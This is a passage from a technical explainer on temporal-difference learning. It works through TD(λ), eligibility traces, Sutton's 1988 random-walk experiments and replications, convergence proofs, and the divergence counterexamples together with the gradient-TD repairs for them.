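| E | 4 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| F | 5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

TD(0) changes only F. If the same walk happened again, F's new value of 0.55 would raise E by 0.005, so information moves back one state per walk, as it did in Holland's bucket brigade. TD(1) changes every visited state's prediction at once, but it changes D the most, although 0.5 was already correct for D by symmetry. Walks that end on the left will cancel such changes in the long run, but until then D's prediction fluctuates with the outcome of each walk.

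The change for D is doubled because each visit adds 1 to its trace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, Singh and Sutton (1996) studied replacing traces, which are reset to 1 at each visit instead. With these, TD(1) would raise D by only 0.05. They proved that TD(1) gives biased estimates with the conventional trace but not with replacing traces.

A second walk along the same path is a better check on the derivation of TD(1), because the predictions now differ. C, E and F are at 0.55 and D is at 0.60:

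| Move | Change in prediction | Trace for D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | −0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |
| C to D | +0.05 | 1 | +0.05 |
| D to E | −0.05 | 2 | −0.10 |
| E to F | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| F to the end | +0.45 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Total | | | +0.80 |

With a step size of 0.1, D rises by 0.08. The Widrow–Hoff rule gives the same increase, since each of the two visits has an error of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

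### Costs, discounts and fixed intervals

Many predictions concern a quantity that builds up along the way, such as the total delay of a message crossing a telecommunications network. Sutton let Pₜ stand for the cost still to come. If cₜ₊₁ is the cost of the next step, the error becomes

cₜ₊₁ + Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ

and the prediction after the last step is 0. Suppose the program expects a further delay of 30 milliseconds. The next link takes 10, and the program then expects another 25. The error is 10 + 25 − 30 = +5, so the earlier estimate should rise. The rest of TD(λ) stays the same.

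Some processes never end. A company that stays in business can pay its shareholders income every year, so the total return on its stock may be infinite and no outcome ever arrives for a supervised method to use. With a discount factor γ, the sum is finite and the error is

cₜ₊₁ + γPₜ₊₁ − Pₜ

This is the same as Witten's discrepancy, except that a cost or payment replaces the reward. Sutton concluded that the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, the rule his thesis used for the critic, was best understood as a linear method of this kind.

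In the 1988 version, the trace still fades by a factor of λ alone at each step. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) gives the modern equations, in which the factor is γλ. The reason for the extra γ is clearest at λ = 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, all predictions are 0, and a reward of 1 arrives on the third step. The reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81 from the starting state. With the modern trace, TD(1) moves that state's prediction towards 0.81, but with the 1988 trace it would move the prediction as if the reward were worth 1. Setting λ to 0.9 in the 1988 equations corrects this, so the two versions differ only in how λ is defined, as long as the 1988 λ is no greater than γ.

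Predicting a week ahead requires more preparation because successive forecasts are about different days. Monday's forecast is for next Monday and Tuesday's is for next Tuesday, so they need not agree. Sutton's solution was to learn a separate forecast for each of the next seven days. Monday's seven-day forecast and Tuesday's six-day forecast are then about the same day. If the first is 40 per cent and the second is 60 per cent, the program should raise the seven-day forecast for days like Monday.

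Sutton drew a general procedure from these cases. One finds a family of related predictions, writes an equation that links each prediction to a later one, and uses any mismatch between the two sides to change the weights. He pointed out that formulating a dynamic programming problem takes very similar steps.

### Changing the weights during a sequence

The derivation of TD(1) kept the weights fixed until the end of each sequence, but all the earlier temporal-difference methods had changed them after every step. For updates after every step, Sutton kept Samuel's safeguard against false errors by calculating both predictions in each comparison with the current weights.

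Even with this precaution, updating after every move doesn't exactly match the Widrow–Hoff rule. On the second walk above, it raises D by 0.0796 instead of 0.08.

Van Seijen and colleagues call that explanation the *forward view*, in which the learner moves each prediction towards an average of several targets. With λ = 0.5, the next prediction gets half the weight, the prediction two steps ahead gets a quarter, and so on, and the actual outcome gets the rest. With λ = 1, the outcome gets all the weight. In the second walk, the forward view with λ = 1 moves D towards 1 once for each visit, first from 0.60 to 0.64 and then to 0.676. TD(1) moves it to 0.6796 because the trace counts both visits in full, although the first correction should have made the second one smaller.

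The gap becomes serious when a walk visits the same state many times. About one walk in 90 visits D at least 12 times. If every prediction starts at 0.5 and a walk visits D 12 times before ending on the right, TD(1) raises the prediction for D by 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, to 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. The forward view gives 0.86. Van Seijen and colleagues warn that combining a large step size with a large λ can easily make the weights grow without limit, even on simple tasks.

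Researchers long accepted this mismatch as unavoidable. In 2014 van Seijen and Sutton introduced *true online TD(λ)*, which makes two small changes to the update rules and matches a step-by-step version of the forward view at any step size. In the 2015 tests on randomly generated processes, signals from a prosthetic arm and an Atari game, it often learned faster than ordinary TD(λ) and never more slowly.

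### Combining TD(λ) with backpropagation

Backpropagation assigns credit among the parts of a network and temporal-difference learning assigns it over time, so Sutton considered the two easy to combine. TD(λ) only requires the derivative of the prediction with respect to each weight. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features, that derivative is the feature the weight multiplies. In a multilayer network, backpropagation can calculate it.

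Sutton's technical note *Implementation Details of the TD(λ) Procedure* (1987), which he expected to become an appendix to the 1988 paper, shows that TD(0) needs almost no change to ordinary backpropagation. The program passes the temporal-difference error back through the network in place of the usual error, and treats the later prediction as a constant. Anderson's networks, which had no traces, worked in much the same way.

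For larger values of λ, the program must also use each error to correct earlier predictions, but by the time the error is available, the hidden units are responding to a new observation. The program therefore runs the backward pass before then, computing the derivative of the current prediction with respect to every weight, and adds each derivative to that weight's trace. When the next prediction arrives, the program updates each weight by multiplying the same error by that weight's trace.

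Suppose a network forecasts the chance of rain on Saturday, and the forecast's derivative with respect to one weight is 0.30 on Monday and 0.05 on Tuesday. With λ = 0.5, the weight's trace on Tuesday is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.20. If the forecast falls by 0.15 from Tuesday to Wednesday, a step size of 0.1 changes the weight by 0.1 × (−0.15) × 0.20 = −0.003.

If the weights change during the sequence, a derivative calculated on Monday is slightly out of date by Wednesday. The equation in the 1988 paper uses the current weights for all the derivatives, which in a network would mean storing the old observations and processing them again. The equations in the note keep each derivative as first calculated. For a weighted sum, both methods give the same derivatives, because each derivative is a feature and does not depend on the weights.

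A network with several outputs needs more memory, because each weight must have a separate trace for every output it affects. Sutton estimated that the extra traces multiply memory and computation by roughly the number of outputs, while learning during the sequence divides memory and peak computation by roughly the sequence's length. By that estimate, a network that predicts three quantities over sequences of 100 steps would need about a thirtieth of the memory of conventional backpropagation. A network with 50 outputs and sequences of five steps would need about ten times as much memory as conventional backpropagation.

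## The experiments and proofs in Sutton's 1988 paper

TD(1) uses less memory than the Widrow–Hoff rule but makes the same weight changes, so it predicts no better. Any gain in accuracy must come from values of λ below 1. A gain seems unlikely at first, because TD(0) corrects most predictions towards the learner's own later predictions, even though the true outcome is available at the end of every sequence.

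### A new position that leads to a bad one

Sutton used a game to show how a prediction can be a better target than the outcome. A program has reached one position many times and lost 90 per cent of those games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the position is worth 0.1. In its next game the program goes from a position it has never seen to the bad one, and wins anyway. The Widrow–Hoff rule moves the new position's value towards 1, and TD(0) moves it towards 0.1.

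TD(0) has the better target here, because the new position led to one that usually loses and the win was luck. If the program had lost, the Widrow–Hoff target would have been 0, which is also less accurate than 0.1. Over many games the Widrow–Hoff targets average 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.3. The TD(0) target is wrong only by the error in the bad position's value. Sutton acknowledged that such errors always exist and that this kind of example cannot show how much they matter.

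The same game can also make TD(0) fail. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the program reaches it from the new position. The new position is then worth 1. The Widrow–Hoff rule learns this, while TD(0) keeps pulling the value down towards that of the bad position. This game lacks the Markov property that TD(0) relies on, because the path to the bad position affects what happens next. Treating "the bad position, reached from the new one" as a separate state would restore the property, but the program would then have to learn that state's value without help from its earlier games. Sutton conceded that this kind of problem causes more trouble for TD methods than for supervised learning, but expected the order of states to be helpful more often than misleading.

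### The random-walk experiments

Sutton measured the difference on the random walk described in the previous section. Each state's true value is the average of its two neighbours' values, with A at 0 and G at 1. The values for B to F therefore rise in equal steps: 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ on every set: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. He measured the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error over the five states, and averaged it over the 100 sets.

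In the first experiment, the program went through all ten walks, added up the weight changes, and applied the total, then repeated this with the same walks until the weights settled. With a small step size, they settled at the same values wherever they had started. The error was lowest at λ = 0 (about 0.19) and highest at λ = 1 (about 0.25), with a standard error of about 0.01.

This result is not a contradiction, because the Widrow–Hoff rule, trained in this way, minimizes the squared error only on the ten walks in the training set. On average, six of the ten reach B, and the Widrow–Hoff rule bases its prediction for B on those six outcomes alone. TD(0) bases it partly on the prediction for C, which draws on every walk through C, including those that never reached B.

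In the second experiment the program went through each training set only once, starting with all predictions at 0.5 and updating them after every walk. Sutton repeated this with a range of step sizes. Again λ = 1 was the worst, but now the best value was about 0.3.

Sutton attributed the change to TD(0) passing information back by only one state per walk, which is a handicap when the program processes each walk only once. A program could avoid this delay by working backwards through each walk, correcting F towards the outcome, then E towards the new value of F, and so on. But it would have to store the whole walk first, which would lose the saving in memory.

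### The erratum and later replications

The journal *Machine Learning* later published an erratum with a corrected graph for the first experiment. The figures of 0.19 and 0.25 come from this graph. The best and worst values of λ are the same as in the original text.

Several people have repeated the experiments, often as coursework. Among them are *Solving Five-step Random-Walk problem with TD(λ)* (2015), *Temporal Difference for Credit Assignment and Exploration of TD(λ) Family* (2024) and Merrill, in *Temporal Difference Prediction*:

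| | Error at λ = 0, repeated | Error at λ = 1, repeated | Best λ, repeated | Best λ, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, corrected | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | about 0.3 |
| *Solving Five-step Random-Walk problem with TD(λ)* | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| *Temporal Difference for Credit Assignment and Exploration of TD(λ) Family* | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0 | about 0.3 |
| Merrill | – | – | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

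All three found that λ = 1 performed worst in both experiments. Merrill's different result for repeated presentations probably comes from the stopping rule. Sutton did not say exactly when to treat the weights as settled, and Merrill stopped as soon as one pass changed them by less than 0.03 in total. That is probably too early for TD(0), which needs many passes to carry outcomes back to the middle of the line. Merrill also noticed that the shape of the curve changed with more passes.

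The size of the errors is a bigger puzzle. At λ = 1, the final prediction for a state is the average outcome of the walks that visited it, with each walk counted once per visit. For ten random walks, the expected squared error of these averages works out to about 0.038 per state, so the RMS error should average no more than about 0.195. The 2015 figure of 0.17 is within this limit, but Sutton's 0.25 is higher even than the 0.236 that a program would have if it learned nothing and predicted 0.5 everywhere.

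The 2024 replication came closer to Sutton's numbers, but it limited walks to 20 steps and used a step size of 0.0044, both chosen to bring the results nearer to the original. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that those numbers are right. The ranking of the methods looks reliable, but the published error values look too high, and the 1988 paper does not give enough detail to find out why.

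The best λ of 0.3 also depends on the set-up. In *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, Singh and Dayan derived formulas for the exact average error after any number of walks. For a line of 19 states and a fixed step size of 0.05, the best λ started high and generally fell as the number of walks grew. With a large λ, the error falls faster at first but settles at a higher level. A large λ also works well when the initial predictions are far from the truth, but Sutton's starting value of 0.5 was never off by more than 1/3.

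Singh and Dayan warned against drawing conclusions from a small, arbitrary number of walks, because the settings that look best after those walks may make the error grow without limit later. Simulated averages can also be unreliable. In one case with only five states, the average over more than 12 million runs still did not match the exact curve, because a few runs had enormous errors.

### Theorem 2: the average prediction converges

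According to Sutton, nobody had yet proved that any TD method was stable or reached the correct predictions. Theorem 2 in the 1988 paper proves that linear TD(0) does so on average, under these conditions:

- The process is an absorbing Markov chain, which is a Markov process in which every sequence eventually ends. The outcomes must have finite expected values.
- The states' feature lists are linearly independent. No state's list is a weighted sum of the other states' lists.
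- The program updates the weights after each complete sequence, with a fixed step size that is small enough.

The initial weights and the probabilities of starting in each state can be anything.

The proof begins with a formula for the true values. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one nonterminal state to another. Let h be the vector whose entry for each nonterminal state is the probability of ending at the next step times the expected outcome if the sequence ends there. In the random walk, h is ½ for F and 0 for the other states. The true values v satisfy v = h + Qv, which is the Bellman equation without discounting, so h = (I − Q)v, where I is the identity matrix.

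The rest is easiest to follow when each state has its own feature, so that the weights w are the predictions. The program visits state i an average of dᵢ times per sequence. Each visit moves its prediction by α times the gap to the next prediction or outcome, and the average of these targets is h + Qw. If D is the matrix with the numbers dᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the expected change over one sequence is

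αD(h + Qw − w) = −αD(I − Q)(w − v)

So if e is the list of errors in the average predictions, one more sequence changes it as follows:

new e = e − αD(I − Q)e

The sum of the squared errors then changes by −2α × eᵀD(I − Q)e plus a term proportional to α². For small α, the first term determines the sign of the change. The sum therefore shrinks if the matrix D(I − Q) is *positive definite*, meaning that eᵀD(I − Q)e is positive for every nonzero e.

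In the random walk, the average numbers of visits to B, C, D, E and F are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying everything out gives

2eᵀD(I − Q)e = ½e_B² + e_D² + ½e_F² + 1.5(e_B − e_C)² + 2.5(e_C − e_D)² + 2.5(e_D − e_E)² + 1.5(e_E − e_F)²

Every term is a square with a positive coefficient, so the sum is zero only when all five errors are zero. The last four terms grow with the differences between the errors of neighbouring states. The first three grow with the errors in D, where walks begin, and in B and F, from which they can end. Without these three terms, the sum would also be zero if all five predictions were wrong by the same amount. Including them lets the proof rule out the constant scores that Samuel's procedure could not correct.

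Sutton proved the general case by adding D(I − Q) to its transpose and comparing each diagonal entry of the sum with the rest of its row. Other linearly independent features introduce an extra factor into the matrix, but Sutton showed that the average errors still go to zero if α is small enough.

The theorem concerns only the average predictions over all the sequences that might have occurred. With a fixed step size, the predictions in a single run keep fluctuating with the latest outcomes. Sutton conjectured that gradually shrinking the step size would remove these fluctuations, and that TD(λ) also converges on average for λ between 0 and 1. Other researchers later proved stronger convergence results that covered both conjectures.

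The condition on the features is much more restrictive. The lists can be linearly independent only if each has at least as many features as there are states, so a checkers program would need about 5 × 10²⁰ weights. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the approximators that made large problems manageable, such as Samuel's 16 terms or Anderson's networks. It also requires Q to stay fixed, so it does not cover a critic whose actor is still learning.

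### Theorem 3: what TD(0) learns from limited data

Theorem 3 covers the first experiment, in which the program trains repeatedly on the same training set. It again requires linearly independent features and a small step size, and the program must update the weights only after each complete pass. Under these conditions, the predictions of linear TD(0) converge, not just their average, and Sutton identified the values they reach.

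Those values come from a *maximum-likelihood* model, the model that makes the observed data most probable. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood probability of heads is 0.7. For a Markov chain, the model's probability of moving from one state to another is the proportion of observed moves out of the first state that went to the second. TD(0) ends with the predictions that would be exactly right if this model were true. A standard name for these predictions, used in Machado's lecture slides, is the *certainty-equivalence estimate*.

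Merrill gives a small example with two walks:

- D, C, D, C, B, A, with outcome 0
- D, E, F, G, with outcome 1

B led only to A, so TD(0) values it at 0. E and F led only towards G, so both are worth 1. The program left C once for B and once for D, and it left D twice for C and once for E. This gives two equations:

V(C) = ½ × 0 + ½ × V(D)

V(D) = ⅔ × V(C) + ⅓ × 1

The solution is V(C) = 0.25 and V(D) = 0.5. The Widrow–Hoff rule instead gives each state the average outcome over its visits. Both visits to C and two of the three visits to D were followed by an outcome of 0, so the rule gives V(C) = 0 and V(D) = 0.33.

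| State | True value | TD(0) | Widrow–Hoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| RMS error on the two walks | | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| RMS error from the true values | | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The Widrow–Hoff rule fits the two walks better but is further from the truth. (The match between the last row and Sutton's published figures is a coincidence.)

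A program could also build the maximum-likelihood model and solve its equations directly. With n states, this takes memory proportional to n² and up to n³ operations per update, while TD(0) needs memory and operations proportional to n. For 1,000 states, the program would store a million numbers for the model, compared with a thousand for TD(0). TD(0) reaches the same answer without storing the model, although it needs many passes through the data.

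Sutton called these predictions optimal, but noted that maximum likelihood is only one of many kinds of optimality. It does not guarantee the smallest error. Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, showed that maximum-likelihood values are typically biased when a process can return to earlier states, as the random walk can. The bias disappears quickly as the data grow. They also constructed cases in which a plain average of outcomes has a smaller expected error than TD, and others in which its expected error is larger.

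Their analysis also helps explain the result for D. When there is no discounting and every relevant sequence passes through a state, the maximum-likelihood value equals the average outcome with each sequence counted once. Every walk starts in D, and one of the two ended at G, so TD(0) gives 0.5. The Widrow–Hoff rule gets 0.33 only because it counts the first walk twice. For D, TD(0) therefore has no advantage over a simple average that ignores repeat visits. Its better value for C, however, comes from combining the two walks.

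The maximum-likelihood model also uses only the observed data, even when the true probabilities are available. In the example, it gives D a two-thirds chance of moving left, although the true chance is one half. When the moves are a learner's own actions, their true probabilities may be available to it. The method in *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) uses these probabilities to reweight the updates, and it had lower errors than TD(0) on three test problems.

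### Does TD learn faster?

Theorem 2 gives the predictions that TD(0) approaches with unlimited experience, and the Widrow–Hoff rule approaches the same ones. Theorem 3 gives the predictions that TD(0) approaches with unlimited passes through limited data. Neither theorem covers how good the predictions are after one pass through ten walks. Sutton argued that a method that approaches better final values should also be better after the first step, but acknowledged that this was not a proof. The 1988 paper's evidence for faster learning came from its second random-walk experiment and from earlier results with more complicated systems.

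Schapire and Warmuth (1994) proved upper limits on the errors of a slightly modified TD(λ) relative to the best linear predictor, without assuming that the data came from a Markov chain or any other random process. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compared TD with averaging outcomes on Markov chains, storing a separate value for each state. They found that, with plenty of data, the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors depends on how often sequences from different starting states pass through the same later states.

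One of their examples is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click go to a common checkout page, where some of them buy. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5 per cent of them click, and 10 per cent of those buy. Each version produces about five sales, and an estimate from sales alone has a typical error of about 45 per cent. TD multiplies each version's click rate by a single purchase rate estimated from all 5,000 clicks. This reduces the typical error to about 14 per cent.

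If the version of the page also affects how many people buy at the checkout, the TD estimate is biased, as in Sutton's counterexample. The shop could remove the bias by treating each version's checkout as a separate state. But then no two versions would share a later state, and TD would give the same estimates as the sales figures. To learn faster, TD therefore needs a state description that leaves out as much of the past as it can without causing bias. Cheikhi and Russo left open how a program should find such a description.

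TD's advantage can be much larger when a program needs only the difference between two states' values, such as when choosing between actions. In one simulation with 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of the other method's for single values, but up to 100 times smaller for a difference. Once two sequences reach the same state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out when the two values are subtracted.

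### The claim about supervised learning

Sutton's broadest claim was that most problems to which people then applied supervised learning were really multi-step prediction problems suited to TD methods. His examples included speech recognition, process monitoring, target identification and market trends.

The random walk could not support such a general claim. It has five states, the program can always tell them apart, and the Markov property holds exactly. A program learning from sound recordings has none of these advantages. If its description of the sound so far leaves out something that matters later, TD methods can learn the wrong values, as in the counterexample.

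TD learning has succeeded mainly in reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it one of the most influential ideas in that field, and Cheikhi and Russo write that most successful applications of reinforcement learning use it. TD learning did not replace supervised learning in speech recognition, where systems still learn mainly from recordings paired with transcripts. Language models also learn from sequences, but in their initial training they predict the next word or part of a word, which the text supplies immediately. In Sutton's terms this is a single-step problem, so TD methods have no advantage.

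The saving in memory also matters less than it did in 1988. Cheikhi and Russo note that many reinforcement-learning programs now store their observations and train on them repeatedly, even though TD methods would let them discard each observation after use.

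## When temporal-difference learning converges with approximate values

Sutton's 1988 convergence proof applied only when λ = 0, the predictions were averaged over many possible runs, and the program had at least as many weights as states. Over the next nine years, other researchers removed all three restrictions. The third mattered most for large problems. A program with fewer weights than states usually cannot represent the true values exactly, so the questions become where its predictions settle and how far they are from the true values.

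### General λ and single runs

Peter Dayan's 1992 paper, *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ*, extended Sutton's result beyond λ = 0 and allowed predictions to be any weighted sum of fixed features. But Dayan proved convergence only in the mean. If a prediction ends at 0.3 in half of all runs and at 0.7 in the other half, its mean is 0.5, although no run ends there. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, called this form of convergence "rather weak" and noted that Dayan's analysis did not directly give a bound on the final error.

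Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, which appeared in a journal in 1994, proved that the predictions themselves converge to the correct values with probability one. Their theorem covers TD(λ) with a separate value for each state, whether the program updates after every step or after every sequence. It has these conditions:

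- There are finitely many states, every sequence eventually ends, and every state can occur.
- The costs have finite variance.
- The discount factor γ and λ are not both 1.
- The step sizes for each state add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Step sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail it because their sum is finite, which means the program might stop before reaching the correct value. A fixed step size also fails it because the squares add up to infinity.

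The proof relies on the targets being better on average than the current estimates. If γ is 0.9 and no estimate is wrong by more than 10, the average TD(0) target is wrong by no more than 9. Shrinking step sizes average out the remaining noise. This argument fails when states share weights, because fitting the weights to the better targets can increase the largest error again.

### The projected Bellman equation

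*Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives an example with two states, A and B, that shows what happens when there are too few weights. From either state, the process moves to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8. A move from B to B earns a reward of 1, and all other moves earn a reward of 0. With γ = 0.5, the true values are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

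The program has one weight, w, and one feature, which is 2 in A and 1 in B. Its estimates are therefore 2w for A and w for B, and no choice of w makes both correct.

Suppose w is 0.4, so the estimates are 0.8 and 0.4. The average estimate for the next state is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, or 0.24 after discounting. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is then 0.24 for A and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 for B. The program cannot represent these numbers either, so it needs the w that comes closest. If the squared error in A counts for 0.2 and the one in B for 0.8, the shares of time the process spends there, the best choice is w = 0.58. Repeating both steps gives 0.66, then 0.70, and eventually 0.727:

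| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at w = 0.727 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| Right-hand side of the Bellman equation | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Closest values the program can represent | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| True value | 0.64 | 1.44 |

The estimates do not satisfy the Bellman equation, but they satisfy the *projected Bellman equation*:

V̂ = ΠTV̂

Here T replaces the estimates with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The *projection* Π then replaces the result with the closest set of values that the features can represent. For λ above 0, T instead uses the averaged targets of the forward view.

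A program running TD(0) never carries out either operation in full, because that would require the transition probabilities. It takes small steps whose average direction leads to the same solution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that linear TD(λ) converges with probability one to the only solution of this equation, for every λ from 0 to 1. They assumed that the program follows one endless run of the process under a fixed policy, with a discount factor below 1, and that every state keeps recurring with a steady long-run frequency. They also assumed that the step sizes meet the same condition as before, never increase, and don't depend on what the program observes. Infinite state spaces require further conditions.

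The features must also be linearly independent, but this condition is weaker than the one in Sutton's theorem, which applied to the feature lists of different states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy required only that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. A checkers program with 16 weights can meet this requirement, and they noted that it is not essential.

### How the final error depends on λ

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy measured the error by squaring the error in each state, weighting it by the share of time the process spends there, adding up and taking the square root. They proved that

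final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error

where the smallest possible error is that of the best available weights. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper factor, (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)). For γ = 0.9 the two factors are:

| λ | Original factor | Sharper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the example with A and B, the smallest possible error is 0.708, at w = 0.88, which is where TD(1) converges. TD(0) ends with an error of 0.734. The original bound allows an error of up to 1.417 and the sharper one up to 0.818, so choosing λ = 0 increases the error by much less than either bound allows.

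These results are consistent with Sutton's random walk, where λ = 1 was the worst choice. Every state there had its own weight, so the smallest possible error was zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of the same work, point out that every λ leads to the true values when the features can represent them. Sutton also measured errors after limited data, while the bound concerns the error after unlimited data. Bertsekas (2015), in *Lambda-Policy Iteration*, explains that a λ closer to 1 generally brings the solution closer to the best available one but adds noise to estimates from simulation.

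### Why the policy must choose the states

The convergence proof depends on how often the program updates each state. It measures the distance between two sets of values with the same weighting by time. Applying T replaces the difference at each state by γ times an average of the differences at the next states. Averaging cannot increase the mean square, and in the long run next states occur with the same frequencies as current states, so T multiplies the distance by at most γ. The projection uses the same weighting and never increases the distance. Repeating the two operations therefore leads to a single solution from any starting point.

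If the program updates states with other frequencies, the projection uses a different weighting and may increase the distance by more than T reduces it. A new pair of states shows this most simply. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimates are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, and the correct weight is 0. The first state always leads to the second, and the program updates w only on this move. The error is

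0 + γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

and since the feature is 1, the update is

new w = w + α(2γ − 1)w

where α is the step size. If γ is greater than ½, every update makes the weight larger in magnitude. Hanna, in lecture slides for the University of Wisconsin, starts with w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The first update gives 10.98, and after 100 updates w is about 115,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Whenever the first estimate rises by 1, its target rises by 2γ, so the gap widens.

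A program that followed the process would also update the second state. If the sequence ends there with a reward of 0, the error is −2w and the feature is 2, so the update changes w by −4αw. Together, one small update of each kind changes w by about α(2γ − 5)w, which shrinks w for every γ up to 1. The update frequencies do not have to match the process exactly. With γ = 0.99, one update of the second state for every four of the first is just enough to stop the growth.

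Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a general version of this failure. If a program draws states from a fixed distribution chosen without regard to the process, there is some process and some feature for which TD(0) diverges. They credited Sutton with pointing out that TD(0) would no longer diverge in an earlier counterexample if the program sampled states by following the process.

But it is often useful to sample states differently, for instance to explore. In *off-policy* learning, a program estimates the values of one policy from states that it visited under another. Sutton and Barto called the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad".

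Ordinary TD(0) can still converge off-policy in special cases. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) covers reversible processes, which look statistically the same run forwards or backwards. Convergence also requires a limit on the discount factor, which depends on how far the sampling departs from the policy's own. Reversibility alone would not be enough, because the process that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used to prove that off-policy TD(0) can diverge is also reversible, since its next state does not depend on the current one.

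### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird's 1995 paper *Residual Algorithms* contains a well-known example with seven states and eight weights. In a common version, the policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, and every reward is 0. The program updates all seven states equally often, although the policy would stay in the seventh forever.

The estimate for each of the first six states is 2wᵢ + w₈, and the estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, one update for each state, all calculated from the same starting weights, gives:

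| | Each of the first six states | Seventh state |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 12 |
| Target | 11.88 | 11.88 |
| Error | +8.88 | −0.12 |
| New estimate | 3.89 | 13.06 |

The error for the seventh state is negative, but its estimate rises by more than 1 because all seven states share w₈ and six of the seven updates increase it. The next targets are therefore higher, and the weights grow without limit.

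This example differs from the cases that Sutton's theorem covers only in the choice of which states to update. Setting all eight weights to zero gives the correct values exactly, so too few weights cannot be the cause. The seven lists of features also meet Sutton's condition of linear independence. Every move is certain, so chance plays no part either.

### Divergence with a nonlinear approximator

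Correct sampling is not sufficient for convergence if the approximator is nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a process with three states in a ring, where all costs are zero, so the correct value of every state is zero. At each step the process stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability. The approximator has one adjustable parameter. As this parameter increases, the three value estimates, plotted as a point in three dimensions, trace a slowly widening spiral around the origin.

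In the plane of this spiral, applying T once multiplies a point's distance from the origin by γ/2 and rotates the point by 60 degrees about the origin. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimates are 10 units from the origin, the target is 4.5 units from the origin. To reach it, the estimates would have to move 3.9 units sideways and 7.75 units inwards.

But the program can move only along the spiral. If the spiral goes outwards by 0.1 for every unit sideways, the forward pull is 3.9 − 0.1 × 7.75, or about +3.1. So the parameter increases and the estimates move further from the origin, although every target is closer to the origin than the current estimates are. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the approximator "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

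### Repairs that follow a gradient

TD learning treats the later prediction as a constant, so its updates are not the gradient of any fixed error. Baird proposed a method that is: reduce the squared difference between successive predictions and take the effect of the weights on both into account. In the example with estimates w and 2w, the update becomes

new w = w − α(2γ − 1)²w

which never increases the weight if the step size is small.

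Baird's method can settle on the wrong values when the next state is random. Suppose state S leads with equal probability to X, which always pays 1, or to Y, which always pays 0, with no discounting. The correct values of S, X and Y are 0.5, 1 and 0. Using one observed next state at a time, the method settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. It moves the values of X and Y towards that of S because this reduces the differences that chance creates. To avoid the bias, the program needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state. A simulator can supply them, but a real process usually goes on to just one.

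In 2008 and 2009 Sutton and colleagues published *gradient TD* methods that need only one next state. One of them, TD with gradient correction (TDC), keeps a second set of weights u that learns to predict the TD error δ from the features. If p is this predicted error, and xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of feature j in the current and next state, the updates are

new wⱼ = old wⱼ + α(δxⱼ − γpx′ⱼ)

new uⱼ = old uⱼ + β(δ − p)xⱼ

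where β is a second step size. In Hanna's example δ is 9.8. Once u has learned to predict it, the change in w is 0.1 × (9.8 − 0.99 × 9.8 × 2) = −0.96, so the weight falls to 9.04 instead of rising to 10.98.

TDC converges off-policy with linear features, but it roughly doubles the number of weights, adds a step size to tune, and often learns more slowly than ordinary TD on problems where both work. It converges to the solution of a projected Bellman equation weighted by the off-policy sampling, so Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's error bound no longer applies. Maei and colleagues (2009) extended the approach to smooth nonlinear approximators, but guaranteed convergence only to a local solution.

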